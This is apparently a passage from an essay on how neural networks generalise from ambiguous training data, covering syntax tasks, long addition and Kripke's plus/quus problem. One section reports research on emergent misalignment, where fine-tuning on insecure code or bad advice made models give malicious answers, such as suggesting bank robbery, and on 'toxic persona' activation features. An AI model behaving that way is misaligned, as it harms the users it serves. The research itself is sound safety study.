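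*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) recounts Noam Chomsky's 1971 argument that children all adopt the structural rule, although they hear few sentences that show it is needed. To see whether a network shares this bias, researchers train it only on sentences where both rules give the same question. In work from 2020, recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, had a clear bias toward the word-order rule. The 2021 paper found a similar bias in transformers.

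In a companion task, the network must change past-tense sentences to the present. "The keys to the cabinet rusted" should become "The keys to the cabinet rust", because the verb agrees with "keys". A learner that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would write "rusts". The nouns in each training sentence are either all singular or all plural, so both rules give the correct verb.

*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) trained one network on both tasks, using examples that fit only the structural rule for one task and fit both rules for the other. With unambiguous question examples, the network also used structure for tense, but with unambiguous tense examples, it still used word order for questions. If it had learned a general preference for structure, it should have used structure in both cases. The paper suggests instead that the network used structure for tense because the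 question examples happened to include verbs agreeing with distant subjects.

Later work found that the training task matters. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) trained transformers as language models, which learn to predict the words of a text. Alongside the questions, the training data included plain statements for the network to copy. Removing these statements sharply reduced structural generalisation on questions but made little difference to tense.

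The plain statements fit both rules because they don't show how to form a question. But they include subjects with relative clauses, such as "the boy who is smiling", which the network would otherwise never be trained on. Data that fit two rules equally well can therefore still affect which one a network learns, probably by changing how it represents sentences.

The predictions of similarity and simplicity here depend on how the learner represents a sentence. If it represents a sentence as a string of words, "move the first auxiliary" is a short rule, and the test sentence resembles the training sentences because it also has a first auxiliary to move. If it represents clauses, "move the main auxiliary" is just as short, and the relevant similarity is between main clauses. Researchers chose the two rules before training, so the tests were fair, but the results are mostly evidence about the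 networks' representations.

### From insecure code to bad behaviour in general

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result they called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of the answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

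The examples fit at least two rules, "write insecure code but otherwise behave as before" and "behave badly". These rules call for different behaviour on every request that isn't for code. In a control, Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code alone therefore can't have caused it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it also arose from training on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers to the same kinds of request did not have this effect.

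The size of the effect varies widely. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets. Insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, although it made the models more discriminatory on a different test. One model hardly changed on any dataset, perhaps because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual design untouched. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Its models at first seemed to recover after a few good examples, as Wang and colleagues' had, but the apparent recovery depended largely on response length.

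Similarity seems to predict the wrong result. A user who says he feels bored has little in common with one who wants a Python function, so training on code should hardly change the model's answer to him. Simplicity seems to do better, but which rule is simpler depends on what the model can already represent. Although "behave badly" is a shorter rule than "behave badly when writing code", the model already behaves well, so a small exception for code might take fewer bits than a change to all its habits.

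Nobody predicted the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) says that Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident, and argues that researchers should study it as an ordinary question about how models generalise from training data, without likening models to people.

### Why the broad change comes more easily

The leading explanation is that the model could already behave badly in general before fine-tuning. In learning to predict human text, it learned to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. The fine-tuning rewards only insecure code, but strengthening a malicious character makes such code more likely, and that character also behaves badly in other situations.

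Wang and colleagues looked for these characters in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They found a direction that was most active on speech by morally dubious characters, and called it the "toxic persona" feature. Pushing the original model's activations in this direction made it misaligned, and pushing a misaligned model's activations the other way made it behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did the same in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by changing single features. When they searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

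*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of activation directions that were common to four unrelated kinds of bad data and already present in the model before fine-tuning. Keeping these directions out of the activations during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to an untouched model produced it. This is strong evidence about how the change happens, but it doesn't yet show that the model adopts the broad rule because it is simpler.

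Other results bear more directly on simplicity. Wang and colleagues trained models with only a numerical reward for wrong answers, instead of examples to imitate, and the models still became broadly misaligned. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Marty and colleagues similarly suggest that, in training generally, earlier learning can make an otherwise complex rule simpler. The persona paper also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. We should expect this if a narrow rule needs a separate clause for each subject.

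In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite a direct comparison by Anna Soligo and colleagues that found the broad solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. Zhang's team then trained one model on one set of risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time, to look for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. On 320 test questions, when one run fitted the advice better than another, it scored at most about 2 points out of 100 higher on behaviour elsewhere. A narrow solution may still exist, but ordinary training didn't find it.

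They also tested a version of the similarity account that uses the model's activations. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much each test question's activations overlapped with those of the training questions. After fine-tuning, they measured how well the changes in the training questions' activations could reproduce the change in each test question's activations. In a middle layer, the overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in this second measure, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it accounted for only 26%.

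Similarity measured inside the model before fine-tuning therefore predicts which questions will have their answers change in the same way as those to the training questions. Comparing the wording of the questions would probably not have revealed this similarity. The measure does not predict whether the new answers will be harmful, because the harm comes from the answers in the training data, which it leaves out.

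## Whether language models learn addition or a substitute

Researchers can turn Kripke's example into an experiment by training a network only on sums of short numbers and then testing it on longer numbers.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) did this with six small language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They fine-tuned each model on 50,000 sums of numbers up to a certain length and tested it on new sums. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

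| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, plain | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0 |
| SmolLM-135M, column decoder | 6 digits | 99.3 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, number codes | 20 digits | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, column labels | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
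| Lucie-7B, plain | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie-7B, number codes | 30 digits | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

The collapse in accuracy is too large to be explained by longer sums giving more chances for error. If Lucie-7B's errors were independent across digits, and the sums behind its 98.6% accuracy averaged 15 digits, it should get about 97% of 32-digit sums right. It got only 13.6% of sums with 31 and 32 digits right.

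### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Barman and colleagues say they examined six ways to prevent the collapse. The column decoder replaces the model's usual output with digits produced column by column, starting with the units. The number codes add information about a number's size and digits to the model's input. The column labels, adapted from an earlier method called Abacus, mark each digit's column. These labels helped most on the longest sums, although they contain no information about carrying.

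The researchers tried other remedies on a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. They told Llama-3.1-70B to assume "yes", read from left to right, and switch to "no" at the first negative number. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. They also trained small transformers to write out each step of this procedure, and tried a different formula for the networks' attention layers. Writing out the steps moved the collapse to longer sequences but did not prevent it.

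The problem of plus and quus does not predict the collapse, although Barman and colleagues say it does. Kripke's sceptic makes no prediction about what anyone will answer, and his argument would apply just as well to a model that had answered every sum correctly so far. The collapse is evidence about which method the models selected, because it shows that they did not adopt one that works for longer numbers. Barman and colleagues are right that success on a finite set of longer sums wouldn't prove that a model had learned addition, but neither would success on the further tests they propose.

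### Forming a function and applying it

These further tests cover ten models, with up to 70 billion weights. In one test, a model reads a word problem about Janet, who gets 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the general formula for her daily income, (a − b − c)d, and then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 53 and then 89, and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is $3,485.

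On 214 pairs of problems like this, Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the second problems directly and 86.9% by applying its formula. Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% directly but only 72.0% with its formula. When the researchers increased the largest quantity in each problem to 13 digits, the score with the formula fell to 43.5% for Qwen3-32B and 30.4% for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the right formula more than 85% of the time.

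The drop probably reflects trouble with long calculations more than a failure to see that a formula applies to any numbers. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the large quantities, already matched to their variables, without asking it to use its formula, it scored 45.3%, almost the same as with the formula. They had turned off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning, which limits what the results show about those models at their best.

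In another test, the prompt gave a complete procedure for adding column by column and asked the model to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit answers came with a correct record. For 55900 + 40560, it recorded a 0 for every digit of the answer and then gave the correct total, 96460. It must have found the total in some other way, so we can't tell from its record which rule it used.

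### Current models on long sums

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on sums of 1 to 100 digits, asking for just the answer. Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, but it still made mistakes when it didn't use the code or miscopied the result.

Most errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. Together, these accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three.

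Close carry errors look largely like independent slips. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns involve a close carry, so a model with p = 1% would handle every close carry correctly in 82% of 100-digit sums but only 13% of 1,000-digit sums. Accuracy would decline gradually, whereas it collapses in the small fine-tuned models.

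*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that raising GPT-5's reasoning from minimal to maximal increased its accuracy on addition from 76.6% to 98.4%, judged on the first 15 significant digits.

Newer models do better still. *Sketchpad* (2026) compares systems on exact sums of 10 to 1,000 digits, with 20 problems at each length. At 1,000 digits and with high reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 17 and Gemini 4 Argon got 9. Two open models, Mistral-Large-4 and gpt-oss-120b, got none, although both answered all 20 of the 10-digit problems correctly. If close carries were GPT-6.1 Sol's only difficulty, 19 out of 20 would mean it got about one close carry in 3,900 wrong. These scores measure the networks' own arithmetic only if the models could not run code.

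The best language models can therefore mostly add numbers much longer than those they usually encounter, at least when they can work through a sum before answering.

Even with a calculator, smaller networks can fail to add numbers longer than those they were trained on. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba, a network that reads text with a fixed amount of memory, to pass five-digit sums to a calculator. Mamba did this perfectly but rarely succeeded with longer numbers, presumably because it still had to copy them into the command.

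### How networks add

The best-understood method comes from small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. Put each number on a 12-hour clock, at 30° per hour. To add 8 and 7, turn the hand 240° and then another 210°. It ends at 450°, which is the same position as 90°, or 3 o'clock. A network can combine two angles by multiplying and adding their sines and cosines, for example with the identity

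cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

It can then score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the hand. The correct answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 both score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. A second clock, whose hand moves 150° per hour, makes the difference larger because 2 and 4 score −0.87 on it. Adding the two scores gives 3 a total of 2 and every other answer at most 1.

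Researchers call this the Clock algorithm. By 2023 they had also found a variant called Pizza, which starts from half the combined angle. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that larger language models use a similar method for ordinary sums. The models represent a number as a point on a helix, which circles like a clock hand and rises as the number grows. Middle layers read the helices for the two numbers, and later layers read a helix for their sum.

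The paper doesn't establish exactly how the network produces the helix for the sum, and this helix affected Llama 3.1 8B's answers less than those of other models. The paper also suggests that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms.

In 2025 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described a more mixed method, mainly in Llama models. As Bie and colleagues summarise it, each problem activates several independent, flawed mechanisms that together favour the correct answer. Suppose that for 47 + 36 one mechanism favours every number from 80 to 89 and another favours every number ending in 3. Only 83 is in both groups. This method may overlap with the trigonometric account, since a clock with ten hours gives the last digit of a sum. Nikankin and colleagues studied only short sums that the model answers in a single step, so their result doesn't show how a reasoning model adds 1,000-digit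 numbers.

Having the right information inside the network isn't enough for a model to add longer numbers. Barman and colleagues trained simple detectors to read last digits from the internal state of Llama-3.2-1B just before it answered. The detectors identified the last digit of the sum 12.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, where guessing would give 10%, and 84.8% of the time with the added number codes. But the version with the codes got only 0.1% of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than those in training.

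### Shortest, nearest or neither

Column addition has a short description that works for numbers of any length. It needs a table of 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry, and an instruction to move one column left. If the fine-tuned models had learned this procedure, their accuracy should not have collapsed on numbers one or two digits longer than those in training. So they did not learn the method with the shortest description, at least as a programmer would measure it.

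Similarity between whole numbers doesn't explain their answers either. If 50,000 training sums were spread evenly over all pairs of numbers up to a million, the training sum nearest to a new pair would typically be about 2,000 away. A learner that copied the answer to that sum would get several digits wrong. The models gave exactly the right answer to most new sums of the trained lengths, so they must have used something more than similarity to remembered sums.

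Similarity between columns is a better explanation. A few thousand sums show every entry of the single-digit addition table many times, so a learner that compared columns could add numbers it had never seen. It would also add a 21st column correctly if it treated that column like the others. Qwen3-0.6B apparently did not treat it that way, and its accuracy on longer sums improved most when labels marked which digits belonged together. What counts as going on in the same way depends on the learner, as it does with Wittgenstein's pupil, and here researchers changed it by changing how the sums were represented.

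Simplicity may still explain the result if we measure it in a language that suits transformers. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) describes a 2024 conjecture by Zhou and colleagues that a transformer can extend a task to longer inputs if a simple enough program for the task exists in RASP. RASP is a small programming language modelled on what transformers do. Addition is awkward for a model that writes its answer from left to right, because the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 4999 + 5000 is 9999, but 4999 + 5001 is 10000.

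The number of weight settings that solve a task may matter too. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) calculates the share of weight settings that make a single-layer transformer correct on every input of length n. This share shrinks in proportion to 1/n³ for the INDEX task and is zero for parity. In earlier experiments, transformers did worse on longer inputs for tasks where the share shrinks faster. This agrees with the idea that training tends to find functions that many settings compute. But addition was not among the paper's four tasks, so we don't yet know whether the same calculation would predict the collapse on longer sums.

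The best explanation is that the small fine-tuned models learned a method suited to sums of the trained lengths, rather than finding the shortest method or relying on the nearest example. How far their method extended beyond those lengths depended heavily on how the researchers represented the numbers.

### A symmetry that fixes the continuation

For some tasks, a condition on the learner can determine exactly how it continues to longer inputs. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, study functions that turn one list into another, such as reversing it. A filter deletes every item that fails some test, such as "is even". A function f is *filter-equivariant* if, for every filter and every list, filtering before applying f gives the same result as filtering afterwards:

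f(filter(list)) = filter(f(list)).

Suppose f also treats all values alike, so that replacing the items in the input replaces them in the same way in the output. Then what f does to every list is determined by a single example, in which f turns [2, 3] into [3, 2].

1. Since f treats all values alike, it turns [2, 4] into [4, 2] and [4, 3] into [3, 4].
2. Deleting 4 from the unknown output must leave [3, 2], so 3 comes before 2.
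3. Deleting 3 must leave [4, 2], so 4 comes before 2.
4. Deleting 2 must leave [3, 4], so 3 comes before 4.
5. The output is therefore [3, 4, 2].

A quus-like function that reverses two items but leaves three items in place would break the condition. It would leave [2, 4, 3] unchanged, so deleting 4 from the output would give [2, 3] instead of [3, 2].

The condition also excludes some sensible functions. One writes the first item once, the second twice and the third three times, so it turns [3, 7, 5] into [3, 7, 7, 5, 5, 5]. If we delete the 3 before applying the function, the 7 becomes the first item and appears once instead of twice. A learner that assumed filter equivariance could never learn this function, so the assumption is an inductive bias that suits only some tasks.

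Addition is outside the theory, because a filter-equivariant function can't produce any item that wasn't in its input. A similar condition for addition would be that raising either number by 1 always raises the answer by 1. Together with 0 + 0 = 0, this condition determines every sum. Quus violates the condition, because 56 quus 1 is 57 but 57 quus 1 is 5.

Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their symmetries "could be subject to skeptical regress", and they don't claim to have answered Kripke. Any finite record of a learner's behaviour that fits filter equivariance also fits a version that holds only for lists of up to, say, a million items. If engineers built the symmetry into a network, they could predict how it would treat longer lists, but the sceptic would still ask what makes it true that the network has the full symmetry and not the limited one.

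### Finite machines and normal operation

Kripke raised this question about machines in general in a series of unpublished talks. In *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, Ramos-Díaz (2026) develops the argument from those talks using a simple device that Edward Stabler described in 1987 to try to refute Kripke. The device is a wire that receives electrical pulses at one end and sends the same number out at the other. Stabler took it to compute the identity function, which returns whatever number it is given.

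Suppose the wire can't carry more than ten pulses and sends out nothing if it receives more. Its behaviour then also fits a function that Ramos-Díaz calls quidentity, which matches identity for small numbers and gives 0 for larger ones. We would call the wire a limited identity device, but people brought up on quidentity would call it an excellent quidentity device. We can use physics to explain why the wire stops, perhaps because it overheats, but not to decide whether stopping is a failure. Every physical machine has some such limit, because it has finite parts and eventually wears out.

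Stabler replies that what a mechanism computes depends on more than its past outputs. In his account, a machine computes a function if the laws of physics guarantee that it would produce that function's values if it operated normally for long enough in suitable circumstances. The wire computes the identity function because, if it kept working normally, it would pass on eleven pulses just as it passes on ten.

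Jeff Buechner, drawing on Kripke, objects that using the word "normally" already assumes the answer. For a quidentity device, stopping after ten pulses is normal, and sending out eleven would be a fault. Ramos-Díaz distinguishes two meanings of the word. In the first, a machine behaves normally if it does what physics leads us to expect, so the overheating wire is normal. In the second, a machine behaves normally if it follows its rule correctly, which we can judge only if we already know the rule.

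This objection seems to succeed against Stabler's definition as it stands. Someone could repair the definition by specifying physical conditions, such as a temperature limit, without mentioning a function. But then we would need a reason to use those conditions rather than others to decide what the wire computes, and physics doesn't supply one.

Ramos-Díaz goes much further, arguing that because people plainly follow definite mathematical rules, the human mind can't be wholly physical. But Kripke's sceptic questions whether people do follow definite rules. Calling the mind non-physical doesn't explain how it singles out addition, and Kripke's objections to special feelings and basic states of meaning apply whether or not those states are physical.

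The designers' intentions only partly settle whether a language model has learned addition. Its trainers presumably wanted correct sums, so we can call 5 a wrong answer to 68 + 57. But they didn't design the mechanism that produces its answers, and they may not know what it is. Their intention gives us a standard for judging the network, but it doesn't show that the network follows the rule they had in mind. If the model passes the sum to a calculator, the same question arises about the calculator, which also has a largest number it can handle.

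Studying the mechanism can still help us choose between descriptions. One network might apply the same column procedure repeatedly and stop at 1,000 digits because it runs out of memory. With more memory, the same procedure would give correct sums for longer numbers. Another network might have learned a separate procedure for each of 20 columns, so it would need new training, not just more memory, to handle a 21st. We have better reason to say that the first network adds and has a limit, even though the sceptic can describe that limit as part of its rule. To reject his description, we need a principle for counting running out of memory as an interruption, and we can't find that principle by examining the network more closely.
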